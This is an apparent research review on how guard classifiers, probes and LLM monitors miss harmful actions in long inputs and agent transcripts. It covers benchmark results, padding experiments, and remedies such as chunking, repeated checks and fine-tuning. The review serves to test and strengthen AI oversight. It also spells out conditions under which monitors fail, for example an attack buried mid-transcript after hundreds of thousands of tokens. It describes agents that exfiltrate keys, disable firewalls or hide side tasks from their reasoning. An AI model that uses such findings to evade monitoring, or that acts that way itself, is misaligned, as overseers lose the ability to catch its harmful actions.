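The decline also occurs with text other than Wikipedia. In a smaller test of six guards, the average miss rate rose from 16% to 51% with source code as the surrounding text, and from 31% to 73% with conversation.

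### Is dilution the main cause?

When Chen and colleagues filled the inputs with copies of the harmful passage, the average miss rate rose from 15% to 33%, an increase of 18 points instead of 51. They therefore attribute most of the loss to dilution. The 18 points are only a rough estimate of the effect of length, because hundreds of copies give the guard hundreds of chances to detect the harm.

For prompts, the miss rate was also higher when the harmful passage took up less of the input. It was 26% when the passage made up at least half of the words and 68% when it made up less than 0.5%. The command makes up 0.01% of the hypothetical 600,000-token session.

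*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. Five guards judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

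Adding a single document caused most of these changes, and increasing the number to ten had little further effect, so She and colleagues doubt that length is the main cause. The result also counts against the dilution explanation, since ten documents dilute a question far more than one does. They found that Llama Guard 3 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on prompts, but in Chen and colleagues' test its miss rate rose from 34% to 62% as inputs grew from 256 to 1,024 words.

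The difference may come from how the inputs were built. A retrieval prompt has a fixed format that marks the user's question, while Chen and colleagues often placed the harmful passage in the middle of unrelated text. An agent's transcript has markers for messages and tool calls, but not for a dangerous command inside a script. Dilution is still the best explanation for the large losses at tens of thousands of words, a length She and colleagues did not test. At shorter lengths, the presence of other material may matter more than its amount.

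### What changes inside the guard

Chen and colleagues examined six of the guards at three stages:

1. **Attention.** They measured how much attention the last token, where the model produces its verdict, paid to the harmful passage. Averaged over all layers, this fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between 256 and 32,768 words.
2. **Scores.** They subtracted the model's score for "safe" from its score for "unsafe". The difference shrank in all six guards and became negative for many dangerous inputs.
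3. **Verdicts.** When the difference is negative, the guard answers "safe", so the miss rate rises.

Attention to the harmful passage fell only 3- to 5-fold as the inputs became 128 times longer, so the guards were still selecting the passage to some extent. When copies of the passage filled the input, neither attention to it nor the difference in scores declined similarly.

These measurements are correlations, so the researchers also tested the effect directly by hiding everything except the harmful passage and the template in inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they replaced the harmful passage with an equal amount of harmless text, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the inputs, which suggests that some of the original detections had little to do with the harmful passage.

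Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In the six guards, the 5% of heads most responsive to harmful passages accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to those passages. Similar heads already stood out in the models that developers fine-tuned to make the guards, so fine-tuning seems mainly to have strengthened them. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the harmful passage by eight, detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Hiding the surrounding text raised detection by much more, 22.4 points, so weak attention from the last token in these heads is only part of the problem.

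### Two remedies that need no training

The first remedy is chunking. The guard classifies pieces of 64 to 512 words separately, and the whole input counts as unsafe if any piece is flagged. A harmful passage makes up a larger share of a short piece than of the whole input.

The second, attention-head sharpening, changes only the selected heads. It divides their relevance scores by a number τ below 1 before converting them into weights. Suppose 60 harmful tokens each score 5 points higher than 40,000 harmless ones. Together, the harmful tokens receive 60·e⁵ / (60·e⁵ + 40,000), or about 18% of the weight. With τ = 0.5, the difference doubles to 10 points and their share rises to 97%. In a real guard, sharpening also amplifies any harmless token that the head scores too highly.

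The system uses the input's length and type (prompt or response) to look up the piece size or sharpening strength in a table fitted in advance for each guard. If the original guard labels the input "unsafe", the system keeps that verdict.

Chen and colleagues tested both remedies on five benchmarks. SafetyNIAH is their Wikipedia test. MSJ and NINJA contain only long attack prompts, and Qwen3G-long and RShield-long contain model responses padded to as many as 16,384 words. The table gives averages for six guards. The score for MSJ and NINJA is the share of attacks detected. The score for the other three is F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of dangerous inputs detected.

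| Benchmark | Original guards | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNIAH | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| MSJ | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| NINJA | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3G-long | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| RShield-long | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Chunking raised the average score of each of the two NemotronGuards by about 40 points and Qwen3Guard's by less than two, but left PolyGuard's unchanged. The perfect score on MSJ doesn't show that a guard can tell harmful inputs from safe ones, because a guard that flagged every input would also score 100% there.

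At 32,768 words, chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as the original guard, and sharpening processed 1.8 times as many. Chunking also works without access to the guard's internals, whereas sharpening requires access to its attention heads.

False alarms are a greater drawback. On SafetyNIAH, the average false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 29% with chunking and to 22% with sharpening. Without the table that selects the settings, chunking flagged 75% of harmless 32,768-word inputs with 64-word pieces and 35% with 512-word pieces. Real text could produce even more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues screened the Wikipedia filler with a group of guards and removed every passage that any of them flagged.

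### kNNGuard and its bank of short examples

kNNGuard does the job of a guard classifier without fine-tuning. It stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, called a reference bank, and compares each new input with them. One branch compares the last token's hidden states at nine layers of a language model. The other compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. In each comparison, the 13 most similar examples vote, with closer ones counting more. The system then combines the two branches, giving preference to the more confident one.

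Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard with two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. The tasks were detecting harmful content and detecting hallucinations, meaning answers that a given passage doesn't support. The standard bank contained only examples of up to 256 tokens.

On test inputs similar in length to the training data, the hidden-state branch had an AUROC of 0.706 to 0.777 for harmful content and 0.992 to 0.995 for hallucinations. On inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, its AUROC fell to between 0.513 and 0.598 across both tasks and models, which is close to guessing.

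Part of the reason is that long inputs produce different hidden states. Ronchetti compared the average hidden state of the bank's allowed examples with that of new allowed inputs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the hallucination task with Qwen, the similarity was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium inputs (257 to 1,000 tokens) and 0.255 for long ones. The shift can't explain everything, because medium inputs shifted the most but had a higher AUROC than long ones. Some of the shift may also reflect differences in subject and style, since the benchmark combines several source datasets and the short bank came from only one.

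The embedding branch did poorly on the hallucination task even when nothing was cut from the input, apparently because similarity of meaning is too crude a measure for checking an answer against a passage. Its AUROC was only about 0.52 on short inputs, which fit in full, and stayed near chance when Ronchetti used an embedding model that could read the whole text. Truncation was a lesser problem. The original model reads only the first 256 tokens, and the question and answer come after the passage, so the limit removed both from every long input and from 61% to 66% of medium ones.

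The same truncation had little effect on detecting harmful content. The embedding branch still had an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.811 on long prompts, because the harmful topic usually ran through the whole prompt. A single hidden command would be much harder to detect.

Ronchetti first tried a bank with equal numbers of short and long examples, then separate banks for short and long examples, chosen by input length. The second-to-last row of the table adds an embedding model that accepts longer inputs. For the last row, Ronchetti also split each input into windows of about 256 tokens and averaged the two highest window scores. The figures are AUROC on inputs above 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two models.

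| Version | Harmful content, hidden states | Harmful content, combined | Hallucinations, hidden states | Hallucinations, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.554 | 0.721 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Mixed bank | 0.672 | 0.876 | 0.570 | 0.554 |
| Separate banks | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.607 | 0.515 |
| Separate banks, longer embedding model | 0.722 | 0.828 | 0.607 | 0.522 |
| The same, with windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.562 | 0.484 |

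For harmful content, 50 long examples of each kind recovered much of the loss, and windows helped the hidden-state branch further. For hallucinations, no version worked well on long inputs. Windows can't help the hidden-state branch detect hallucinations, because the states it reads partway through the passage come before the answer.

Ronchetti recommends separate banks by default, but on medium-length hallucination inputs, separate banks lowered the hidden-state AUROC from 0.710 to 0.649, while the mixed bank raised it to 0.853. The longest inputs had about 6,500 tokens. AUROC doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen on short inputs would still work on longer ones.

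### Guards trained on agent transcripts and longer text

Ordinary guards also fail on agent transcripts that aren't especially long. *ATBench* (2026) was created partly because earlier benchmarks used short or simplified transcripts, but its 500-transcript version still averages only about nine turns. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that on this version, Llama Guard 3 missed 93% of the dangerous transcripts and Qwen3Guard missed 89%. Dilution may contribute, but these guards learned to recognize harmful requests and answers, not harmful sequences of tool calls.

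Feng and colleagues fine-tuned such guards on complete transcripts of an OpenClaw agent, then tested them on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks, with GPT-5.5 running the agent. Qwen3Guard-8B's miss rate fell from 99% to 9%. Detection remained weaker for data theft, the kind of harm in the hypothetical session.

The improvement came with many more false alarms, which are hard to see in the paper's headline measures. Its accuracy and detection figures imply that the test had 195 dangerous and 68 harmless transcripts. The original Qwen3Guard flagged one of the 68 harmless transcripts, and the fine-tuned version flagged 26 (38%). The experiment also provides little evidence about length, because the main results don't separate short transcripts from long ones and the training tasks had only two to five steps.

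The evaluation of AprielGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard from the software company ServiceNow, comes closer to a test of length. Its developers trained it on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, including records of agents' work. They tested it on long inputs by inserting harmful material into documents of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports and conversations. The guard missed 4% of unsafe content and 2% of attempts to manipulate a model, with false-alarm rates of 1% and 11% respectively. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it missed 22% of the unsafe content and 6% of the manipulation attempts.

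These results are far better than those of most guards in *LongGuard*, although the tests differ and AprielGuard's developers created both its training data and this benchmark. Only 79 of the benchmark's 282 items exceed 24,000 tokens, and *AprielGuard* reports a single score for all lengths. Since no item is longer than the longest training inputs, the test doesn't measure whether the guard works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. A transcript of 600,000 tokens would be almost 19 times as long as the upper limit of the guard's training range.

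## Language models that read whole agent transcripts

Probes and guard classifiers do worse on long inputs largely because their developers trained them on short ones. An LLM monitor works from written instructions instead of labelled examples, and its context window may hold a million tokens, so the hypothetical 600,000-token session fits. If the monitor fails to flag the command that sends out the access keys, truncation isn't the cause, because the command was in its input.

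Some sessions are too long even for a window of that size. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a research project in which a main agent and its sub-agents generated about 13 million tokens. The sub-agents produced 89% of them, but the main agent's share alone was about 1.4 million. A monitor could read such a record only in pieces. An operator can give the monitor a shorter record all at once, which is simple but makes dangerous actions easier to miss.

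### Simple tasks get harder in long inputs

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 language models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, on tasks that stayed the same while the input grew. In the main task, the researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They used eight input lengths and 11 positions for the sentence. Performance fell on every task as the input got longer.

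The decline was faster when models had to infer the sentence's connection to the question than when the two were worded similarly. The better models found both kinds of sentence in short inputs, so the less similar ones weren't too difficult in themselves.

Adding one misleading sentence to the text also lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further. For example, if the question asked for a classmate's writing advice, a misleading sentence might give a professor's. Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when they left them in order. Chroma has no explanation for this.

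All three findings suggest that monitors will have trouble with agent transcripts. A monitor's instructions describe harmful actions in general terms, so they share hardly any words with a command that copies a file to a server. A coding session also contains many legitimate commands that resemble a dangerous one, and it reads as a coherent whole. However, none of Chroma's tasks involved judging safety, so this is only an inference.

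Chroma also tested models on two versions of 306 questions about a user's past chats. One version included the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the other included only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better on the short version. Reasoning before answering raised the scores on both versions but didn't close the gap.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer models handle long inputs much better, but their scores still fall as inputs get longer. In the GraphWalks benchmark, a model reads a long list of links between points in a network and searches outwards from a given point. Agentpedia, drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5's F1 score fell from 91.1 on inputs of 256,000 tokens to 79.4 on inputs of a million, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

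The longer GraphWalks inputs also describe larger networks, which makes the search itself harder, as Chroma pointed out in 2025. On another GraphWalks task, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So a current model can find scattered items in a very long input almost perfectly if it knows exactly what to look for and doesn't have to follow a chain.

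Finding the step at which an agent's work went wrong is closer to what a monitor does. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that language models identify this step less often in longer transcripts. *DeFA* (2026) introduces a method that traces dependencies between steps. With GLM-5.2, the method found the exact step in 45.8% of transcripts with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. It outperformed the competing methods in both ranges.

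Part of this drop would occur even if the model read long transcripts as accurately as short ones, because there are more steps to choose from. Longer transcripts also contain more mistakes that don't affect the outcome. *TRAJDEBUG* closely examined 50 failed sessions and counted 381 errors, of which only one per session was decisive. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. A safety monitor has a similar problem if a long session contains many odd but harmless actions.

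Models can also follow their instructions less reliably when the input is long. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) describes an agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, that audited code by following a written procedure. It passed all the checks in 8 of 10 runs when the surrounding text had about 11,000 characters, and in 3 of 10 with about 299,000 characters of related material (very roughly 75,000 tokens). Ten runs per condition are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the task and the checks were the same in both conditions.

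A model's answers may not show that its accuracy has dropped on a long input. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to track a changing state over 100 turns. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when the models received the full history, but was preserved when they received a verified summary of the state. As accuracy fell, the answers stayed about as coherent and became more stable, and none of the study's warning signals worked reliably across models. Operators therefore can't rely on a monitor's verdicts to look less confident when a transcript is too long for it.

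### Martin and Roger's two tests

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) is the most direct test of LLM monitors on long transcripts. It evaluates Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models available at the time, and varies how much each one reasons before answering.

For the first test, the researchers took a harmless session that one of them had recorded with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a malicious command to one of the agent's tool calls. The command either sent some of the user's data to an outside server or downloaded and ran a script. These attacks are obvious to anyone who looks at the right line, and they closely resemble the theft of access keys in the hypothetical session.

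The second test used transcripts from MonitorBench in which a coding agent deliberately disables a firewall. This behavior is harder to judge because developers can change firewall settings as part of their normal work. Martin and Roger padded these transcripts with harmless Claude Code sessions, either only before the attack or both before and after it.

The monitor's instructions resembled those that Anthropic uses to review finished transcripts. They listed kinds of harm, such as sabotage, deception and weakened security, and described legitimate activities that the monitor shouldn't flag. The monitor had to give its verdict in the first line of its answer, so only reasoning it did before answering could influence the verdict.

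Martin and Roger adjusted each model's instructions until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure the false-alarm rates more precisely, so one model may have flagged transcripts more readily than another. Comparing one model's results across transcript lengths is therefore more reliable than comparing different models.

Because the monitors answered only yes or no, the results also don't show whether they could no longer distinguish dangerous transcripts from harmless ones, or still could but had become less likely to flag any transcript. Asking for a score and lowering the threshold for long transcripts would help only in the second case.

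### How often the monitors missed attacks

On the firewall transcripts, the three models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often when the transcript followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they read it alone.

These factors depend heavily on the monitor's miss rate in the short version. No monitor can miss more than 100% of attacks, so a 30-fold increase is possible only if the miss rate started at 3.3% or lower. A rise from 2% to 60% is a 30-fold increase and a rise from 40% to 80% is only a twofold one, but the second monitor misses more attacks at both lengths.

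The obvious commands were also much harder to detect in long transcripts, and none of the three models caught all of them. The models could identify these commands when the transcript ended right after them, so the additional text caused the misses.

Detection was worst when the attack was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens before a firewall attack and 100,000 after it, Opus 4.6 caught only 5% of the attacks when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, its accuracy also fell, but much less. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the model could use the information needed to detect the attacks, but often only when it reasoned first.

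Chen and colleagues had found the same weakness in the middle of the input for guard classifiers, but Chroma saw no notable effect of position when models searched for a hidden sentence. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that Chroma asked about one particular sentence, while a monitor has to consider every action in the transcript.

More reasoning usually helped, but GPT-5.4 did not benefit from a larger reasoning budget on firewall attacks that came after the padding. Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget, so an operator who raises the limit may get no additional reasoning.

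In a padded transcript, the firewall episode is unrelated to the sessions around it, while in a real long session the earlier work would lead up to the attack. The unrelated padding could make the attack easier to notice, in which case the test underestimates the problem. But the earlier work in a real session could also contain evidence that helps the monitor, such as a user instruction never to touch the firewall.

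All the attacks in the study were confined to a short part of the transcript. Martin and Roger expect that attacks spread over a whole session could be even harder to detect, but they did not test any.

A monitor that would catch a harmful action in a short session can therefore miss it late in a long one, even if the agent is no better at hiding it.

### Reminders and repeated checks

Martin and Roger tried inserting a reminder to look for malicious actions after every tool call in the transcript, because they had observed that models recognized the obvious commands when the text ended with them. The reminders helped models detect these commands, but did not help with firewall attacks that had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

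This difference makes sense if a reminder mainly focuses the monitor on the latest action. A command that sends data to an unknown server looks wrong as soon as the monitor focuses on it. To judge a change to a firewall, the monitor also has to determine whether the task called for it, and a reminder doesn't supply that information.

The researchers also ran the monitor several times during a session, and each time it read everything up to that point. More frequent checks improved detection, because the monitor could catch a malicious action while it was still near the end of the text.

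The table shows what this would involve for the 600,000-token session, with evenly spaced checks. The last column assumes that each check independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm.

| Checks | Tokens read in total | Most text that can follow an action at the next check | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.8 million | 120,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 3.3 million | 60,000 | 18% |
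| 60 | 18.3 million | 10,000 | 70% |

Successive checks read mostly the same text, so their false alarms would tend to coincide, and the real figures would be lower than those in the last column. Caching the model's computations for earlier text can also avoid most of the repeated reading. Still, an operator who adds checks should measure false alarms per session, because a per-check rate understates the false alarms from frequent monitoring.

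Repeated checks solve only part of the problem. They put the attack at the end of the monitor's input instead of the middle, but late in a session the monitor still has to read everything that came before. In tests that resemble this situation, with padding only before the attack, the monitors also missed more attacks.

### Fine-tuning a monitor on long transcripts

Training on long prompts had largely repaired Google DeepMind's attention probe, so it is natural to try the same with an LLM monitor. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on inputs of 65,000 tokens. They compared two kinds of training data:

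- **Inserted attacks.** They put synthetic one-line attacks into genuine transcripts and used the same instructions as in the tests.
- **Artificial logs.** A program generated records such as a company's spending approvals, together with a policy that said which employees needed approval for which kind of transaction. The model had to find violations.

The inserted attacks greatly improved results on the malicious-command test, which was very similar to the training data. They produced no statistically significant improvement on firewall attacks after padding. Martin and Roger suspect the model mainly learned to notice commands that look out of place.

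With the artificial logs, the model improved slightly at finding malicious commands but got worse at detecting the firewall attacks. Adding more varied logs did not help. In this experiment, practice at applying a policy across a long document did not carry over to monitoring, despite hopes that it would.

Martin and Roger consider neither dataset good enough for training a monitor. But the large improvement on similar attacks shows that GPT-4.1 could do better on long inputs than it did with instructions alone. The researchers lacked training data that teaches monitoring in general. The probe had an easier task in this respect, since its long training and test prompts both contained explicit requests for help with cyberattacks.

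### Xu's test from 2 to 64 turns

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested how length affects a different monitoring task. An assistant serves several customers, and the monitor has to decide whether a value the assistant gave one customer, such as a delivery address, came from another customer's data. Xu made correct and leaked values look equally plausible, so the monitor cannot tell them apart from a single transcript.

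The monitor can do better if it also receives a second run of the same request, made after the other customer's data has changed. If the assistant's value differs between the runs, it depended on data the assistant should not have used. In some conditions, Xu gave the monitor this rule and told it to block the answer if the values differ.

The table shows average balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of leaks caught and the share of harmless cases passed. Guessing gives 50%. The averages cover nine models for the single exchange and seven for 16 turns, so small differences between the two columns could come from the choice of models.

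| What the monitor received | Single exchange | 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| One transcript and instructions to imagine a second run | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| Two runs and the rule | 90.0% | 86.3% |

With only one transcript, the monitors did no better than guessing at any length from 2 to 64 turns. Because their accuracy was already at chance on the shortest transcripts, the lack of a decline isn't evidence that they work well on long ones.

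With two runs, average accuracy at 16 turns was about ten points lower without the rule and less than four points lower with it. A monitor told exactly which values to compare may therefore have less trouble with the material around them. Chroma found something similar for questions that closely resemble the sentence the model has to find.

Xu then varied session length from 2 to 64 turns for monitors given both runs and the rule. The assistant always stated the value halfway through. Average accuracy across the seven models declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern. Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points, while the other five held steady or improved by up to nine points.

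The two models that declined were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than guessing on long ones. According to Xu, nothing in their short-session results predicted the decline. Size doesn't explain it, since Qwen-2.5-72B declined and Llama-3.3-70B, which is about as large, was among the five models that did not.

These results have limited relevance to current monitors. The other four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a DeepSeek model, so all seven are old. Each model had at most 40 tokens for its verdict, too few to write a careful comparison. The sessions were also synthetic and much shorter than those in Martin and Roger's tests. Even if every turn had 200 tokens, two runs of 64 turns would total only about 26,000 tokens.

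### Is the decline general or specific to a model?

Martin and Roger tested three monitors, each using a model from a different company, and all three missed more attacks in long transcripts. This suggests a general weakness. Performance also declined for all 18 models in Chroma's tests and for the 13 guard classifiers tested by Chen and colleagues. Xu's results seem to contradict this, since five of the seven models were stable.

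The difference in tasks largely explains the contradiction. Xu's monitors compared two values according to an explicit rule, in fairly short transcripts. Martin and Roger's monitors searched up to 800,000 tokens of additional text for any of several kinds of harm. Xu's task is easier, so it isn't surprising that more models manage it, and a model that performs steadily up to 64 short turns may still fail on much longer transcripts.

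A more serious counterexample is that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro still performed well on prompts of close to a million tokens in tests by Kramár and colleagues. But the attacks in those tests were explicit requests for help, which are easier to recognize than one bad command among thousands of ordinary ones. The tests also largely avoided the middle of the input, where Martin and Roger's monitors did worst.

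Models can also be too suspicious of long transcripts. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that monitors built on Claude models rated harmless transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens as more suspicious than malicious ones. The instructions and the kind of transcript may determine whether a monitor that can't follow a long transcript becomes too lenient or too suspicious.

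Some effects of length work against the agent. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that a specially trained version of Kimi-K2.6 was generally worse at keeping a hidden side task out of its visible reasoning in longer sessions. A longer transcript may therefore contain more evidence, although the monitor still has to find it.

Monitors generally appear to do worse on longer inputs, but the length at which this becomes serious differs greatly between models and tasks. A miss rate measured for one monitor at one length is a poor guide to another monitor, or to the same monitor at ten times the length. Operators need to test each model at the lengths they expect, with attacks in different positions, and measure false alarms at every length.

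A brief search found no such test of monitors built on models released since mid-2026, though one may exist. The GraphWalks scores give some reason to expect that newer models would miss fewer attacks than Opus 4.6 did. But a GraphWalks question specifies exactly what the model has to find, while a monitor has to recognize a dangerous action without knowing what it will look like or whether the transcript contains one.

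## Does failure on formal tasks predict failure of monitors?

Small transformers fail on PARITY and on nested brackets beyond their training range, and safety checkers miss more attacks in long inputs. The failures on formal tasks might seem to explain the missed attacks. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. On some tasks, transformers fail on inputs longer or deeper than those in their training data.
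2. Monitoring an agent includes tasks of this kind.
3. In deployment, monitors read transcripts that are longer or deeper than their training data.
4. Nothing else in the monitor's procedure compensates for the failure.
5. Therefore, monitors will fail on these transcripts.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same monitor, task and transcript. So far the evidence for them comes from different models. Most failures on formal tasks are in small transformers trained from scratch, and the best-documented training ranges are for probes and guard classifiers. But many of the misses are by LLM monitors, whose developers rarely disclose training lengths.

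### Do the failures carry over to large models?

A monitor is far larger than the transformers in these experiments and has read far more text, so it may not fail on the same tasks. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained models that answered at once failed on MAJORITY, which small transformers learn, but could find a link in a list, which small transformers failed to learn from final answers alone. A small transformer's result is therefore weak evidence about how a monitor would do on the same task. But size alone doesn't remove the problem, since the largest LaMDA model did little better on long PARITY strings than one with less than a hundredth of its parameters. We can safely say that large models also fail on some tasks of this kind, but we can't say which ones.

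"Failure" also has a stricter meaning in the formal experiments. A model that answers 90% of balanced yes-or-no questions correctly has failed by the standard of Altabaa and colleagues, while a monitor that catches 90% of attacks is useful. PARITY requires an exact count because changing any single bit changes the answer, but an estimate is enough for many monitoring questions. If an agent's payments add up to $30,000 and the limit is $10,000, an estimate that is off by 20% still gives the right verdict. Failure on a formal task matters most for monitoring questions whose answer can depend on one small detail, such as whether the last change to a permission granted or withdrew it.

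### Sorting monitoring questions by the computation they need

An instruction such as "flag harmful actions" covers many different computations. The table matches each of five monitoring questions with the closest formal task and gives the result for small transformers tested on inputs longer than those in their training data. These matches are analogies and don't prove that the tasks are equivalent.

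| Monitoring question | Computation | Closest formal task | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any command here harmful? | Check every command for one that is | ANY | Generalizes |
| Do these payments together exceed the limit? | Running total | MAJORITY, if all payments are equal | Generalizes |
| Was the agent still allowed to write to this folder? | Latest value of a setting | Last symbol that isn't a filler | Fails |
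| Did the script that ran here come from an untrusted web page? | Trace the command to a file and the file to its source | Two chained lookups | Fails |
| Was this call authorized by the task that opened it? | Match each call with the innermost open task | Dyck-2 | Fails |

The running total is easier than it looks. Suppose an agent makes only payments of $100 and $500. C-RASP, the counting language, can add and compare counts, so it can compute

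total(i) = 100 × (number of $100 payments up to i) + 500 × (number of $500 payments up to i)

and compare the result with 10,000. For 35 payments of $100 and 14 of $500, the total is 3,500 + 7,000 = 10,500, which is over the limit although no single payment is suspicious. The same program works for ten payments or ten thousand. Transformers do fail to generalize on binary addition, but there every digit of the answer has to be right. For a monitor, the harder part is probably deciding which payments belong together.

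To check whether a call is authorized, a monitor must track how tasks are nested, because the call may not belong to the most recent task. Suppose a main agent opens task A, "fix the deployment", and within it task B, "check the settings". Task B opens task C, "upload the test report", and C finishes. The next call uploads a settings file. A monitor that looks for the latest task finds C, which allowed an upload, but the call belongs to B, which did not.

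In practice such nesting is shallow, since the default limits on sub-agents are three or five layers. A transformer can represent a solution for any fixed depth, but the small transformers that learned brackets four levels deep still failed on longer strings of the same depth, so a limit on depth doesn't guarantee success in a long session. A better solution is for the software to write the name of the parent task next to every call in the transcript, so that the monitor only has to look it up.

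Some monitoring questions therefore resemble tasks on which transformers fail, but the degree of resemblance depends on the transcript's format. A tester who constructs an attack knows which kind of computation is needed to detect it, and can report results separately for each kind.

### Missed single commands are not explained by the theory

In the best-documented failures, the monitors tested by Martin and Roger missed single malicious commands in long transcripts. Finding one such command resembles ANY, which is among the easiest tasks in the formal experiments. Small transformers trained on up to 32 bits still solved it at 256. If the formal results explained why monitors fail, monitors would be less likely to miss these attacks than most others.

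One difference is that ANY provides clean symbols, while a monitor has to work out whether each command is harmful. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same monitors recognized the commands as harmful when the transcript ended right after them. In a standard language model, later text can't change the hidden states at an earlier command. If the three monitors work this way, everything they had computed at the command was still available after another 100,000 tokens, but their verdicts didn't use it.

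The trouble therefore seems to lie in the step that resembles ANY, letting one positive case among many determine the answer. The small transformers were trained only on this step, with thousands of labelled examples. An LLM monitor works from instructions and may never have been trained to do it on agent transcripts of any length. GPT-4.1 became much better at finding inserted commands after fine-tuning on similar ones, as one would expect if the architecture can do the task but earlier training hadn't taught it. Finding one bit among 256 is also weak evidence about finding one command among several thousand.

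C-RASP helps predict which tasks a transformer can perform on longer inputs after being trained on those tasks. It does not predict how a model will perform on a task it was never trained for. So a monitoring question's resemblance to ANY is no reason to trust a monitor with it, and a monitor's failure on such a question doesn't confirm the theory.

### Do deployed transcripts exceed the training range?

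Many probes and guard classifiers are clearly used on inputs longer than those they were trained on, since their developers have published the training lengths. For monitors built on commercial models, nobody outside the company can check this.

A model's context window is not a reliable guide to how long an input it can handle well. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on models with windows of one to two million tokens. By 100,000 tokens, performance had already fallen by more than 50% on both harmless and harmful tasks, and refusal rates for harmful requests shifted unpredictably. These were agents carrying out tasks, not monitors judging them, but the result shows that a model can accept inputs at least ten times longer than those on which its performance has already dropped.

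It doesn't show that 100,000 tokens was outside the training range. The models may have trained on inputs that long but on too few of them, or on long documents that never required connecting distant passages. Then the third premise would be false, but the monitor would still fail, for a reason the argument leaves out.

Researchers could test this with an open model whose training length is published. For example, they could build a monitor on a model trained on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and measure its miss rate at 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. A sudden rise after 128,000 would suggest that exceeding the training range causes the extra misses, while a steady rise from the start would suggest dilution or another effect of length that also occurs within the range.

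### Can reasoning, tools or repeated reading compensate?

The formal theories describe a model that answers at once. A monitor that reasons in writing first can work through many steps, which is how GPT-5 solved PARITY. Whether this helps on long transcripts depends on where the attack is. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview includes results for the monitor that reviews the finished work of Anthropic's agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often the monitor flagged attacks with harmless tokens added, and how often it flagged ordinary traffic.

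| Transcripts | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal attack set, 200,000 tokens before | 81% | 87% |
| Internal attack set, 400,000 tokens before | 77% | 87% |
| MonitorBench attacks, no padding | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench attacks, 200,000 tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| MonitorBench attacks, 200,000 before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

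Reasoning helped most when the attack was in the middle, but even then the monitor missed two thirds of the attacks. Reasoning made no clear difference on the MonitorBench attacks when padding came only before them. There were 20 of these attacks, each tested three times, so a five-point gap corresponds to a single transcript. The monitor with reasoning also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic as the one without, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more readily.

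The benefit is probably modest because a monitor can reason only about what it has identified in the transcript. Written steps help with PARITY because the model uses them to process every bit in order, as the task requires. To treat a transcript the same way, the monitor would have to comment on every tool call. At 20 tokens per comment, 3,000 calls would take 60,000 tokens, and a monitor given a general instruction to look for harm is unlikely to write that much.

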